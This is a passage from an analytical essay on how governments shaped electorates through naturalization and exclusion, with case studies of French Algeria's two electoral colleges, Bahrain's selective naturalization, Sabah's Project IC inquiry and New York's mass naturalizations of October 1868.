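This law was a way to hold territory as much as to win elections. Deputies from northern and border districts of mainland France wanted immigrants' sons to do military service like everyone else. Algeria's deputies joined them to get the rule applied in the colony, because they wanted to keep Algeria French. At their request, the law excluded Muslims, although they too were born on French soil to parents born there.

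### Keeping the majority off the roll

A Muslim in Algeria who wanted full citizenship had to accept the French civil code, which meant giving up customs such as polygamy and the preference for sons in inheritance. Colonial officials and many later writers have seen this requirement as the reason so few applied. In the fifty years to 1915, France naturalized 2,396 Muslims out of a population of several million.

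Weil gives good reasons to doubt that religion was the whole explanation. France had let the inhabitants of four towns in Senegal and five in India vote while keeping their own family law, so it could have done the same in Algeria. Muslims who converted to Catholicism remained "Muslims" in law until the state naturalized them. An Algiers court explained in 1903 that the word covered everyone of Muslim origin who had not been admitted to citizenship, and that its meaning was not purely religious.

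Officials also obstructed people who did apply. In 1871 groups from several tribes came to Bougie to complete the formalities. The military authorities jailed the most influential and sent horsemen to tell others to stay at home, and only 82 people registered. In one court office in the mountains of Kabylia, 72 applications lay untouched for two to four years. A reform in 1919 added new routes and new conditions, and by 1930 it had produced 1,547 applications and 1,204 new citizens. This acceptance rate of 78 per cent leaves out everyone whom a mayor or administrator had talked out of applying. Reluctance must also have played some part, since even the reformers of the day accepted that most Muslims wanted to keep their own family law.

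Muslims had some local representation, but the rules kept them in the minority. From 1884 they could hold at most a quarter of the seats on a town council, up to a limit of six, and their councillors could not help choose the mayor. An elected assembly that voted on Algeria's budget from 1898 had 48 European members for 630,000 people and 21 Muslim members for 3.6 million. Each European member represented about 13,000 people and each Muslim member about 171,000. The 1919 reform gave some 425,000 Muslim men a vote in town elections and let Muslim councillors help elect mayors, but it limited them to a third of the council.

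In 1936, Léon Blum's government planned to add 24,000 Muslims to Algeria's roll of 200,000 French voters without requiring them to change their family law. They would have been about one voter in nine. Settler politicians fought the plan, and some suggested that Muslims should instead elect ten deputies and three senators on a separate roll. Weil concludes that the settlers were less worried about parliament than about the mayors. On a shared roll, even a small Muslim vote could have decided a contest between two European candidates, so both would have had to court it. Muslims on a separate roll could elect their own representatives without affecting who ran the towns.

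### The two colleges

After the Second World War, France let most Muslim men in Algeria vote but kept separate electoral rolls. An ordinance of March 1944 put French citizens and about 60,000 Muslims in a first college, or group of voters. (*L'élection législative du 30 novembre 1958 en Algérie* (Droz, 2008) puts the number at about 70,000.) The ordinance chose these Muslims by category, and the text in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2012-259 QPC* (2012) lists former officers, holders of certain diplomas, permanent civil servants, tribal officials and men with French decorations. These were the Muslims with the closest ties to the French state. The other 1,210,000 Muslim men aged 21 or over formed a second college.

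From 1945 each college elected the same number of members to the French parliament. According to course notes from the Université de Béjaïa, the Algerian statute of September 1947 proclaimed political equality and also gave each college 60 seats in a new Algerian Assembly. The demographer Kamel Kateb puts the 1954 population at 984,000 non-Muslims and 8.5 million Muslims, in figures reproduced by the teachers' association APHG. Each Assembly seat therefore represented about 16,000 non-Muslims or 142,000 Muslims, nearly nine times as many. The imbalance was smaller than in the old budget assembly, where it had been thirteen to one, but because the colleges had equal numbers of seats, the majority could still never outvote the minority.

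A clause requiring a two-thirds majority in the Assembly in certain circumstances further strengthened the minority's position, because 41 of the 120 members could then block a decision. *Séance du Vendredi 29 Août 1947* (1947), in the *Journal officiel*, records a debate on the clause. Many of Algeria's representatives wanted a simple majority, and a committee of the upper house tried to confine the clause to budgets and finance.

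People in mainland France had a similar worry about their own parliament. Roudaut (2013) points out in *Les députés des départements d'Algérie sous la IVe République* that about 41 million people on the mainland had 544 deputies, while more than nine million in Algeria had 30. If seats had been allocated in proportion to population, Algeria would have had about 120.

In Kansas, a few thousand arrivals could decide an election because so few people were entitled to vote. In Algeria, France would have needed more than 7.5 million additional Europeans to outnumber the Muslim population in 1954. Naturalizing foreigners and Jews had made the French electorate larger and more secure but could never have made it a majority, so the settlers relied on restricting the electoral roll, which required no migrants. France later accepted a restricted electorate in New Caledonia for the opposite purpose,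 to protect earlier inhabitants against recent arrivals. Migration and exclusion can also work together, as they did in Kansas, where settlers competed to outnumber each other only after the law had excluded the Native nations from the count.

But Algerian nationalists could win seats in the second college, and they would then have been able to speak for most of the country. Officials rigged the elections to prevent this. Whereas fraud in Kansas had supplied votes that one side lacked, fraud in Algeria cancelled votes that the law had just granted. In *Le régime colonial est la négation de la justice*, Ferhat Abbas (1949) called Governor General Naegelen a technician of electoral fraud. Abbas led one of the parties that lost seats, but others agreed with him. An old article on the website of the Institut Tribune Socialiste (2014) quotes a June 1951 report in *Le Monde* that it was no secret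 that the second college's results, in 1948 and again in 1951, often had little to do with what Muslim voters had chosen.

The war of independence began in 1954, and in 1958 Charles de Gaulle's government abolished the two colleges. Jacques Chevallier, a former mayor of Algiers, had written that year that a single college would drown a million French among nine million Muslims. De Gaulle's rules softened the effect by reserving 21 of Algeria's 67 seats for Europeans. This gave them one deputy for every 48,000 people, compared with about one per 100,000 on the mainland. Muslims, including women for the first time, could now elect a majority of Algeria's deputies. But Droz shows that they had little choice, because the independence movement boycotted the election, the army helped assemble the lists of candidates, and nearly all the lists favoured keeping Algeria French. In July 1962, after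 hundreds of thousands of Europeans had left, nearly six million people voted for independence and fewer than 17,000 against.

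## What did selective naturalization change in Bahrain?

Bahrain's government has given citizenship to tens of thousands of foreigners, most of them Sunni Muslims, in a country where most citizens are Shia. This enlarged the Sunni minority without turning it into a majority. The government has kept control of the elected chamber mainly by drawing district boundaries to its advantage, and later by banning the opposition.

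Bahrain is an island state in the Persian Gulf with about 1.5 million inhabitants, fewer than half of them citizens. The Al Khalifa, a Sunni family, have ruled it since 1783. Its first parliament opened in 1973, and the ruler closed it two years later because it had proved able to block government bills (Alsabeehg 2021, *Report on Citizenship Law: Bahrain*). In 2002 King Hamad issued a constitution that created a new parliament with two chambers. Citizens elect the 40 members of one chamber, and the king appoints the government and the 40 members of the other chamber, the Shura Council.

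These rules limit what an opposition can gain by winning. If the chambers cannot agree on a bill, they vote as a single body, so a party that held every elected seat would have only half the votes. An opposition majority could question ministers, reject bills in public and claim to speak for the country, but it could not take power. Bahrain's rulers therefore had less to lose from an election defeat than Westminster's Conservatives did.

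### The king's power to make citizens

Under the citizenship act of 1963, a foreigner can apply for naturalization after 25 consecutive years of legal residence, or 15 if he is an Arab. The rules of 1955 had required only ten. He must also be of good conduct, speak fluent Arabic and own property in Bahrain. The act lets the king waive these conditions and grant citizenship to anyone by order. He can also naturalize any Arab who has rendered Bahrain "great services".

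A naturalized citizen cannot vote or stand for election for the first ten years. The act lets the king waive only the conditions listed before his waiver power, and the ten-year rule comes after it, so on a plain reading he cannot waive the wait. A person naturalized just before the 2002 election would have missed that election and the next two, and could first have voted for parliament in 2014. A government that obeyed the act therefore could not use the votes of newly naturalized citizens to win an election less than ten years away.

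The king could grant citizenship to anyone, but other routes to it narrowed. Until 1989, a child born in Bahrain to a father who was also born there could become Bahraini, provided the father lived there permanently and the child had no other citizenship. The child of a Bahraini mother and a stateless father could too. The ruler removed both provisions that year, when Bahrain had no parliament. A police recruit from abroad may get a passport within a few years, but Alsabeehg notes that, because of the 1989 change, someone whose family has lived in Bahrain for three generations can be stateless, even if his mother is Bahraini.

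### Soldiers, police and a Saudi tribe

Many of the new citizens came to work in the army and the police. Alsabeehg names Jordan, Syria, Pakistan and Yemen as countries of origin. The government advertised in Pakistani newspapers and offered recruits good pay, housing, and citizenship for themselves and their children. It hired 2,500 people from Pakistan in 2011 alone, while it was suppressing a mass uprising. Because there is no public list of naturalizations, activists and analysts can only infer from earlier practice that many of these recruits quickly became citizens.

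Few Shia citizens can get these jobs. In a 2009 survey of almost 500 households by the political scientist Justin Gengler, which Alsabeehg cites, 17 per cent of employed Sunni men worked in the security services and no Shia men did. The sample is too small to prove that the true Shia figure is zero, and another estimate puts it at 5 per cent at most. Either way, the gap is large and hard to explain without deliberate selection.

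The theory in *Ethnic Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (Gengler 2011) helps explain why a ruler would hire this way. Political scientists commonly suppose that Gulf monarchies win their citizens' acquiescence by sharing oil and gas revenue through state jobs and freedom from taxes. Gengler calls Bahrain a "dysfunctional rentier state" because it has the revenue but cannot use it to win the acquiescence of one part of its citizenry. A ruler in that position may prefer not to arm the citizens he has failed to win over.

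The dates also suggest that security was the original motive. By one estimate, the government had naturalized 40,000 to 50,000 people by 1998, including recruits' families. Bahrain held no parliamentary elections between 1973 and 2002, so these people had none to vote in. When elections resumed, most of them could vote lawfully or would soon be able to.

Some later grants look more like an electoral measure. According to Alsabeehg, who relies on a later book by Gengler, Bahrain naturalized 20,000 members of the Al-Dawasir tribe from Saudi Arabia in 2002. They were driven over the causeway between the two countries to vote in the first parliamentary election in almost thirty years. A royal decree of the same year let citizens of other Gulf states become Bahraini without giving up their existing citizenship. The tribe had lived on the island until the 1920s, when a dispute with the British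 drove most of it to the mainland. That history might justify giving its members passports, but it does not explain why people who lived in Saudi Arabia voted straight away when the act required a naturalized resident of Bahrain to wait ten years.

Bahrain has also naturalized people for reasons unrelated to elections or policing. Almost all of its team at the 2016 Olympics came from Kenya, Ethiopia, Jamaica or Morocco, and the Kenyan-born runner Ruth Jebet won the country's first gold medal. Such cases are few, but they show that a royal waiver alone is not a sign of *tajnis*.

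### The Bandar documents

The best evidence of a sectarian plan emerged in September 2006, two months before an election. Salah Al-Bandar, a British citizen advising the Bahraini government, leaked papers about efforts to "improve the general situation of Sunnis" and marginalize Shia citizens, partly through naturalization. The papers indicated that officials regarded Shia citizens as a security threat. The government expelled Al-Bandar, and a court banned the press from reporting on the affair.

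Alsabeehg considers the leak perhaps the clearest proof that naturalization was a deliberate policy with sectarian motives. It is good evidence of intent, though weaker than the evidence from Westminster, where an auditor went through the council's files and the courts tested his findings. No independent inquiry did this in Bahrain. The papers also do not show how many people the government admitted under the plan or where they voted. If the government wanted to outnumber the Shia, the reason could have been fear of a revolt as well as fear of losing seats.

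The government has denied that it selects citizens by sect and says that naturalization follows the law and rewards long residence or service to the country. Around 2001 it gave citizenship to several thousand stateless residents, most of them from Shia families of Iranian origin. This supports the denial, since a government interested only in raising the Sunni share would not have naturalized them. But these families had lived in Bahrain for generations, and the king was then trying to win support for his political reforms, so this one concession is compatible with a long-running preference for Sunni recruits.

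### How many people?

Estimates differ widely, and most come from people with a stake in the dispute. Mansoor Al-Jamri, who published the 1998 figure of 40,000 to 50,000, was then an opposition spokesman in exile. Alsabeehg cites a report for the think tank Chatham House by Jane Kinninmont (2012) for a further 70,000 between 2001 and 2007, which brings the total to 110,000 to 120,000. The highest estimate, which Alsabeehg takes from an article by Omar Al-Shehabi, is up to 200,000, or a third of all citizens, by about 2011. The interior minister gave a much lower number in 2006, but it covered only Asians, a term that in the Gulf usually means people from South Asia and countries further east. The dispute was also about Jordanians, Syrians, Yemenis and Saudis, so his number could not settle it.

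The census offers a rough check. It counted 405,667 Bahraini citizens in 2001 and 568,399 in 2010, an increase of 40 per cent, or about 3.8 per cent a year. Natural increase (births minus deaths) would rarely produce such growth alone. The number of additional citizens it leaves unexplained depends on its rate.

| Assumed natural increase per year | Citizens expected in 2010 | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
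| 2 per cent | 484,800 | 83,600 |
| 2.5 per cent | 506,600 | 61,800 |
| 3 per cent | 529,300 | 39,100 |

The unexplained group includes some of the formerly stateless Shia, foreign wives of Bahraini men, and exiles who returned after an amnesty. It excludes new citizens who lived abroad, such as the Dawasir. Even so, the range makes Kinninmont's 70,000 plausible and a total of a few thousand very unlikely.

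The figure of 200,000 is harder to believe. Alsabeehg cites a 2009 study by Gengler that put the Shia share of citizens at 53 to 62 per cent. Applying that share to the 2010 census leaves between 216,000 and 267,000 citizens who were not Shia. If 200,000 of them had been naturalized, Bahrain would have had at most 67,000 other Sunni citizens, and perhaps as few as 16,000. That is far too few, given that Sunnis made up almost half of the population in the 1940s. The estimate could be closer to the truth if it counts children born in Bahrain to naturalized fathers, or if Gengler's interviewers missed recruits who lived in closed compounds. But a total of around 100,000 by 2010 fits the other evidence better.

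Alsabeehg suggests that naturalization may have accelerated after the 2011 uprising. The 2020 census gives little support to this. It counted 712,362 citizens, so growth had slowed to about 2.3 per cent a year. A sharp fall in the birth rate could hide some naturalization, but probably not an acceleration.

### What the newcomers could have changed

Voters can decide a contest between government and opposition only if the opposition takes part. Al-Wefaq, the largest Shia political group, took part in two of Bahrain's six general elections since 2002.

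| Election | Al-Wefaq's position | Seats won, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Boycotted | 0 |
| 2006 | Took part | 17 |
| 2010 | Took part | 18 |
| 2014 | Boycotted | 0 |
| 2018 | Banned | 0 |
| 2022 | Banned | 0 |

In 2002 al-Wefaq and three other groups boycotted the election in protest at the powers of the appointed chamber. With the main opposition absent, the Dawasir could have affected only contests between candidates acceptable to the king. Their votes would have been more useful for raising turnout, which had become the test of whether the boycott had worked. About 53 per cent of the roughly 243,000 people on the roll voted. If 20,000 Dawasir were on the roll and all of them voted, turnout among everyone else was about 49 per cent.

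Al-Wefaq ended its boycott in 2006. In 2010 all 18 of its candidates won, but it was still three seats short of a majority in the 40-seat elected chamber. If seats had matched Gengler's estimate of the Shia share of citizens, Shia voters could have filled 21 to 25 of them. The Shia were still a majority of citizens after decades of naturalization, so naturalization cannot explain why their party held a minority of seats.

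Malapportionment explains the result. The government draws the districts by decree, and in 2010 the largest Shia districts had more than ten times as many voters as the smallest Sunni district in the south. Al-Wefaq's candidates won crowded constituencies by huge margins, but their surplus votes gained the party no more seats. Unlike French Algeria, which had two electoral colleges, Bahrain puts all voters on one roll, but its district map similarly reduced the weight of the majority's votes.

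Naturalization made this kind of map easier to maintain. If 58 per cent of voters are Shia and all live in 18 districts, while everyone else lives in the other 22, the average Shia district has 1.7 times as many voters as the average Sunni one. If 60,000 of the Sunni citizens counted in 2010 had never been naturalized, the Shia share would have been about 65 per cent, and the same division of seats would have given the average Shia district 2.3 times as many voters. The government could still have drawn such a map, but the inequality would have been more obvious.

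New voters might have made a more direct difference in mixed districts. In 2006 several candidates from Waad, a secular left-wing group allied with al-Wefaq, lost run-offs in these districts. Waad blamed the losses on about ten general polling stations, where citizens could vote regardless of their home district. A candidate's observers at an ordinary station know roughly who lives in the area and can challenge a stranger, but at a general station beside a highway or the causeway they cannot tell whether a soldier with an address in the district has ever lived there. The opposition suspected the government of using these stations to direct the votes of soldiers and naturalized citizens to the seats where it needed them.

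A few hundred new voters placed like this could have decided a close district, and in 2006 the opposition was four seats short of a majority in the elected chamber. Waad's main evidence was that its candidates did better at local stations than at general ones, but soldiers and police officers could also explain that gap. They tend to favour the government and often work far from home, so they would use general stations more than other people do. To settle the matter, researchers would need the roll for each close district, with the date on which each voter became a citizen, but Bahrain does not publish these records.

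Many other new voters probably made no difference, since those who settled in Sunni towns near military bases added votes to seats that pro-government candidates already held. Under the ten-year wait, the 70,000 people naturalized between 2001 and 2007 would have started voting between 2011 and 2017, when there was no longer an organized opposition to defeat. But the government reportedly broke this rule and let them vote at once, in time for the 2002 and 2006 elections, when their votes could still have helped.

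After 2010 it largely stopped mattering whether naturalization changed election results. All 18 al-Wefaq members of parliament resigned in 2011 over the killing of protesters, and the group boycotted the 2014 election. A court dissolved it in 2016 and Waad in 2017. A 2018 law then barred former members of dissolved groups from standing for parliament. The government would have won the 2018 and 2022 elections with any electorate, so the results are no evidence of what naturalization changed.

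### Opposition from Shia and Sunnis

The policy also provoked opposition. Gengler reproduces photographs of a January 2009 rally against political naturalization, where protesters carried a banner calling it a betrayal of the nation. Two years later, by his account, hundreds of thousands of Bahrainis joined protests against the ruling family. Their grievances included the constitution, the electoral districts and the naturalization of foreigners, including those the government had recruited to protect itself from unrest.

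The policy angered Shia citizens, but the government lost few votes as a result because most of them already supported the opposition. Losing Sunni support would have been more damaging, and many Sunnis disliked the policy too. They complained that the newcomers competed with them for public housing, school places and government jobs, and did not share local customs. Sunnis had particular reason to resent foreign recruits to the police and army, because Sunni men could expect to get those jobs. Some of the policy's best-known critics were Sunni, including Ibrahim Sharif, the leader of Waad.

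These complaints did not lead Sunni districts to support the opposition. In 2011 large Sunni crowds rallied in support of the monarchy, which suggests that fear of the Shia opposition outweighed irritation with the newcomers. A government that naturalizes people to strengthen one community can probably rely on that community's patience as long as it feels threatened by the other.

### Taking citizenship away

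From 2012 Bahrain also revoked citizenship on a large scale. The first group to lose it, in November of that year, included two former al-Wefaq members of parliament. Isa Qassim, the country's most prominent Shia cleric, lost his in 2016. Alsabeehg reports that at least 990 people had lost their citizenship by April 2019, most of them linked to the opposition. The king then restored it to 551 people, which left about 440 without it.

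The legal grounds for revoking citizenship had widened. A 2013 change to the anti-terrorism law allowed courts to revoke it, and this became the most common route. The authorities could already revoke the citizenship of someone who harmed the security of the state, and a 2014 amendment extended this to anyone who harmed the kingdom's interests or failed in the "duty of loyalty". In 2019 the power to revoke citizenship on terrorism charges passed from the courts to the cabinet, acting on a proposal from the interior minister.

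Denaturalizing 990 people removed an insignificant number of votes, an average of about 25 in each of 40 districts and less than 0.3 per cent of the roll. It did more to remove leaders and frighten their followers. It also affects later children, because Bahraini citizenship passes through the father. Those born after he loses it do not acquire it, so one man can have some children who are citizens and others who are stateless.

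The power to revoke citizenship also gives the government leverage over its new citizens. A naturalized person can lose his citizenship if a court convicts him of a crime against "honour and honesty" within ten years, or if he lives abroad for five years without permission. The rule on living abroad does not apply to people from other Gulf states. A recruit whose job, house and passport depend on the interior ministry has strong reasons not to join a protest, however he votes.

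The revocations resumed in 2026. Iran attacked Bahrain in March, during its war with the United States, and in April the government stripped 69 people of citizenship for expressing support for Tehran, according to Dawn's *Bahrain expels three lawmakers from parliament in row over royal decree* (2026). The king also issued a decree abolishing the right of appeal in nationality cases. The elected chamber of parliament had been chosen without the main opposition groups, but three of its members still refused to vote for the decree. In May their colleagues unanimously expelled them.

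### The postponed election of 2026

Bahrainis had voted every four years since 2002, most recently on 12 November 2022 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Bahrain King Appoints Shura Council Members, Ali Saleh Al-Saleh as Head*). The next election was due in late 2026 but did not take place. In April the king extended the term of both chambers of parliament by a year from 12 December, citing "necessity under the current circumstances" (The Daily Tribune, 2026). The chamber elected in 2022 began its extra session in October. Local elections are also on hold. A decree-law of August 2026 allows the prime minister to keep municipal councils in office for as long as parliament's extension lasts (Akhbar Al-Khaleej, *جلالة الملك المعظم يصدر مرسوماً بقانون رقم (39) لسنة 2026*, 2026).

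The king acted under Article 58 of the constitution, as Gulf Daily News reported in *Legislative term is extended by a year*. Article 58 lets him extend a parliament's term by up to two years, so he could postpone the election again, until late 2028.

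## What happened when officials issued citizenship papers before elections in Sabah and New York?

Two New York courts issued about 28,500 citizenship certificates in October 1868, just before a presidential election, and judges allied with the city's Democratic machine signed most of them. In Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, former officials testified that they had given identity cards to more than 100,000 migrants in the 1990s because politicians wanted Muslim votes. These officials had to ignore the law, unlike Bahrain's king, who can lawfully make almost anyone a citizen. In both New York and Sabah, the party the officials are said to have helped went on to win, but it is hard to show that it won because of the new papers.

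### Why federal parties wanted Sabah

More than half of Malaysians are Muslim Malays. In Sabah, which joined Malaysia in 1963, indigenous peoples made up most of the population, and many of them were Christian. The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) led Barisan Nasional (BN), the coalition that governed Malaysia until 2018, but UMNO did not enter Sabah until about 1991. Before then, local Muslim-led parties had represented similar interests there.

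In 1985 a Christian-led party, Parti Bersatu Sabah (PBS), won Sabah's state election. Riots and defections followed, and PBS had to win a second election a year later. It belonged to BN for a few years, left in 1990, and then opposed the federal government until 2002. A larger Muslim electorate would probably have weakened PBS. Sabah also mattered nationally because it elects many federal members of parliament (25 today). According to Malaysiakini's *Citizenship-for-votes probe stirs outrage*, the state became known as a "fixed deposit" of votes for BN.

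Migrants had their own reasons to come to Sabah. *Project Mahathir* (Frank, 2006) describes how war in the southern Philippines drove thousands of Muslims across the sea in the 1970s, and Malaysia gave 57,000 of them temporary passes between 1970 and 1977. Many more Filipinos and Indonesians arrived later, when Sabah needed workers.

Many people born in Sabah had no birth certificate, so the National Registration Department accepted sworn statements in support of identity card applications. Some ethnic groups live on both sides of the border and speak the same languages, which made false statements hard to detect. A blue card proved citizenship and allowed its holder to join the electoral roll. An official who accepted a false statement could therefore make a foreigner a voter without naturalization. The department stopped accepting one form of sworn statement in April 1987, but the alleged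 scheme, known as "Project IC" (for "identity card") or "Project Mahathir", continued into the 1990s.

Kamal Sadiq (2005), in *When States Prefer Non-Citizens Over Citizens*, asked why a state would encourage illegal immigration against its own citizens' wishes, when theories of citizenship predict the opposite. Sadiq argued that illegal immigrants could vote in Sabah because citizenship there was so loosely institutionalized. As Frank summarizes the argument, the dominant Malay parties came to prefer legalizing the immigrants because grateful Muslim newcomers would support UMNO. Broad census categories such as "other Bumiputera" ("Bumiputera" refers to Malays and indigenous peoples) also helped hide how many had arrived.

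This explains how the scheme could work and who stood to gain, but "the state" in Sadiq's title refers to two governments with opposite interests. PBS governed Sabah from 1985 to 1994 and had a strong interest in stopping the practice, but a federal department was responsible for identity cards. PBS members complained to the police, the department and the Election Commission, and one raised the matter in the federal parliament in 1995, without result.

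### What the officials said

Prime Minister Najib Razak agreed to a Royal Commission of Inquiry in 2012, with a close federal election approaching. The commission heard 211 witnesses between January and September 2013. *What is Project IC and why is PBS bringing it up again?* (Santos, 2022) summarizes what several of them said they had done.

Hassnar Ebrahim, a former district chief, said he had signed 500 blank application forms. He also said he had attended meetings chaired by the deputy home minister, Megat Junid, and been asked for a working paper on adding Muslim voters in seats that PBS held. Kee Dzulkifli, a registration clerk, described a task force formed in 1990 that issued more than 100,000 cards. Akob Damsah, who ran a local registration office, thought he had issued at least 100,000 documents and signed as many as 40,000 cards at a house in Kuala Lumpur. He said the recipients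 were told to vote for UMNO.

According to news reports from the first week of hearings, about 100,000 cards dated from 1993, before a crucial state election. The men worked in the same operation, so their accounts may overlap and their figures should not be added together. None of them had a list of names to support his number.

Ramli Kamarudin, who directed the department in Sabah from 1993 to 1995, described a simpler method. He said that two weeks before a state election, Megat Junid told him to give migrants receipts like those the department issued to applicants. Staff coached the migrants on how to vote and took the receipts back afterwards, so the migrants voted without becoming citizens. Ramli spoke of 200 receipts and up to ten seats. If 200 was the total, that would average 20 voters a seat across ten seats, enough to decide only an extremely close contest.

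### What the commission found

The commissioners delivered their report in May 2014, and the government published it in December. The commissioners relied on five former registration officials, whose evidence they thought had "some credibility", and concluded that Project IC "more likely than not" existed. They added that nobody had cross-examined the officials and that the politicians named had denied the allegations (Malaysiakini's *Commission*).

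The commission also found that criminal syndicates and corrupt officials had issued the papers for money. At the report's release, the government's chief secretary, Ali Hamsa, said that the syndicates wanted economic gain and wrongly claimed that the commission "did not bring up any political issues" (Malay Mail). In a passage that Malaysiakini quotes, the commissioners wrote that senior officers had apparently acted under orders from "their political superiors", in pursuit of "a political agenda". But they also cleared the government and the political parties of involvement (Razak, 2014, *RCI clears gov't, political parties in 'Project IC'*).

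Most of the evidence for a profit motive came from the police, who had interrogated 94 suspects, 24 of them from the registration department. Officers told the commission that the cards were for sale. One estimated that the trade was worth about 11 million ringgit, with cards priced from 50 to 1,400 ringgit. That total could represent anywhere from about 8,000 to 220,000 cards. The commissioners noted that the police had seemed satisfied with a financial motive and had not looked for another.

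Profit and politics could easily both have been motives. An official with political protection is in a good position to sell extra cards, and a politician who wants more Muslim voters has little reason to stop him. Ramli's own statements support both explanations. A police officer testified that Ramli had told him in 1996 about 16,000 receipts issued to foreigners, worth a million ringgit, but before the commission Ramli described orders from a deputy minister. The officials may have preferred to confess to greed while detained and to blame politicians later, after leaving office. Cross-examination might have shown which account was truer.

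Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister from 1981 to 2003, testified that he had not heard of Project IC "until recently", and blamed government officers for any illegal cards. He had also told reporters that foreigners in Sabah had received citizenship, but lawfully. He later asked why his former deputy, evidently Anwar Ibrahim, had not stopped such a policy if it existed (Malay Mail, 2014). His political secretary, Aziz Shamsuddin, and a former chief minister of Sabah, Harris Salleh, also denied any part in the project. The opposition politician Lim Kit Siang thought it "inconceivable" that Mahathir had not known.

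Jeffrey Kitingan, who led a small Sabah party, called the findings a "cover up" in The Star's *RCI report* (2014). Wilfred Bumburing, another Sabah politician, asked how a government could fail to notice thousands of identity cards (Rappler's *Inquiry clears Malaysia govt in citizenship-for-votes scheme*). Part of the fault lay in the commission's eight terms of reference, which covered numbers, procedures and the electoral roll, but not who was responsible. Even on the roll, the commission left the number of wrongly registered voters "uncertain" (Malaysiakini). Marshall, Mahali and Januin (2019), in *Contestations over Malaysian Citizenship and the Preliminary Case for Recognising the Stateless*, write that the inconclusive report left Sabahans to draw their own conclusions.

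### Population growth and election results

Sabah had 653,000 inhabitants in 1970 and 955,712 in 1980. The commission reported the largest increase, 78 per cent, in 1991. If that figure measures growth since the 1980 census, the population in 1991 was about 1.7 million.

| Period | Growth in population | State elections |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1991 | 78 per cent, to about 1.7 million | PBS won in 1985, 1986 and 1990 |
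| 1991 to 2000 | About 53 per cent, to 2.6 million | PBS won narrowly in 1994; BN won 65 per cent of seats in 1999 |

PBS won three elections during the period of fastest population growth. Project IC may still have affected elections, because migrants may have arrived years before anyone gave them a card, and children born in those years could not vote until later. The population figures therefore cannot show when migrants began to affect elections.

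The available figures do not show how many migrants received cards. By the time of the inquiry, foreigners made up nearly 30 per cent of Sabah's 3.12 million people, but those officially counted as foreigners were presumably not on the electoral roll. PBS pointed to census figures showing that the number of Malays rose by 1,552 per cent between 1970 and 2000, while the main indigenous groups grew by 162 per cent. Immigration must explain some of the difference, but conversion to Islam and people choosing a different label on the census form could also have contributed. Opposition politicians have claimed that 700,000 people received cards illegally. The national human rights commission's often-quoted figure of 750,000 foreigners includes both people who held genuine cards without approval and people with false papers, expired papers or none.

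The electoral roll offers better evidence. Ong Kian Ming, an opposition member of parliament who had helped analyse the roll, told the commission of 113,850 suspicious identity records. In some, two or more people shared a card number. In others, one person had received a second number and a new date of birth. About 49,000 of these people were on the roll. By his figures, a fifth had registered before 1990 and 54 per cent between 1990 and 2000, so perhaps 36,000 were on the roll by 2000. That is an average of 750 in each of the 48 seats Sabah then had, enough to decide close contests, especially if they were concentrated in a few districts. But some of these records could be clerical errors, and this check would miss a foreigner with a properly issued card in his own name.

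Frank also repeats a calculation based on the 1999 roll, which contained 150,000 local voters born between 1952 and 1960. The Sabah-born population grew by only 120,000 in those years, and usually only 80 per cent of a generation registers. On that basis, about a third of these voters were foreigners. The comparison is shaky because population growth is births minus deaths, so more than 120,000 children must have been born in those years.

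PBS won the 1994 election by a slim majority, but its government collapsed within two weeks because several of its members defected, and BN took office. Illegal voters could have contributed by costing PBS a few seats, since a larger majority would have survived the defections. To test that, researchers would need to compare the winning margin in each close seat with the number of illegal voters there. BN won a majority in 1999, and Frank found that voters divided closely along ethnic lines. But by then BN had governed the state for five years and could offer voters money and jobs.

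Wong Chin Huat, a political scientist writing for the Singapore institute RSIS in December 2025, names three causes of UMNO's rise in Sabah. The Muslim electorate grew as Filipinos and Indonesians gained the vote and as people converted to Islam, the government redrew constituencies in its favour, and Christian politicians split into rival parties after 1994. His explanation is more convincing than one based on Project IC alone, though nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

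### Sabah after the inquiry

The commission's main recommendation was a permanent secretariat to deal with immigrants, and the government accepted it. Removing people from the roll would have been much harder. One former director told the commission that the cards were genuine but illegally issued. The authorities therefore could not find their holders by looking for forgeries. They would have had to reopen the application behind each card, often a sworn statement from decades earlier.

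UMNO did not keep whatever advantage it gained from Project IC's additions to the Muslim electorate. BN held 98 per cent of state seats in 2004 and 2008, but UMNO then split, and two strong local rivals, Gabungan Rakyat Sabah (GRS) and Warisan, grew largely out of its Sabah branch. In the November 2025 election, GRS won 29 of 73 seats, Warisan 25 and BN only six, according to Bernama's *GRS Tops Sabah Polls With 29 Seats* (2025). GRS took eight Muslim seats from UMNO. PBS is now a junior partner in GRS.

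Politicians still find Project IC useful as an accusation. In 2022 PBS claimed that a BN party had been involved, and several UMNO leaders defended their party at a BN convention. But the 2025 campaign was mostly about other issues. Before the vote, RSIS's *Electoral Politics in the East Malaysian State of Sabah and the Future* (2025) concentrated on self-government, revenue and a corruption scandal. Afterwards, Fulcrum's *Sabah First?* listed the contentious issues still to be settled as the state's share of federal revenue, its oil and gas rights, and its number of parliamentary seats.

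### New York in October 1868

Until 1906, any American court with a seal and a clerk could naturalize foreigners, as the New York State Archives explain in *Naturalization under Federal Law (1790-present)*. An applicant needed five years' residence and normally had to declare his intention to become a citizen two years beforehand. A man who had arrived before he was 18 could skip the declaration.

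Tammany Hall, the Democratic organization led by William Tweed, had allies among judges. In the autumn of 1868 it was fighting a presidential election and running the mayor of New York City for governor. After the vote, the strongly Republican Union League Club asked Congress to investigate, and the House of Representatives appointed a committee. *The Wig and the Jimmy* (1869), an anonymous and fiercely anti-Democratic pamphlet, retells the evidence. Its language is a reason for caution, but its basic figures come from the sworn testimony of court officials.

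| Court | Certificates in 1868 | In October alone |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pleas | 3,145 | 1,645 |
| Superior Court | 20,103 | 18,432 |
| Supreme Court (a trial court, despite its name) | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| Total | 33,318 | 30,147 |

The year's total was nearly four times the earlier average and more than twice the previous record. The Supreme Court had never naturalized people in such numbers. One judge, George Barnard, handled all its naturalization cases at evening sittings. In the Superior Court, John McCunn handled most of them.

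The judges could not have examined these applicants properly. At the Court of Common Pleas, which even the pamphlet's author considered honest, an ordinary case took about five minutes, and the committee thought a judge could handle at most twelve an hour. At that rate, Barnard's 10,070 cases would have taken about 840 hours, but he sat for perhaps 14 evenings, usually for three or four hours. Witnesses saw him swear in more than a hundred men at once, and court staff turned away reporters and lawyers. Over 96 per cent of his certificates, compared with about half at Common Pleas, went to men who had supposedly arrived as minors and so needed no earlier document.

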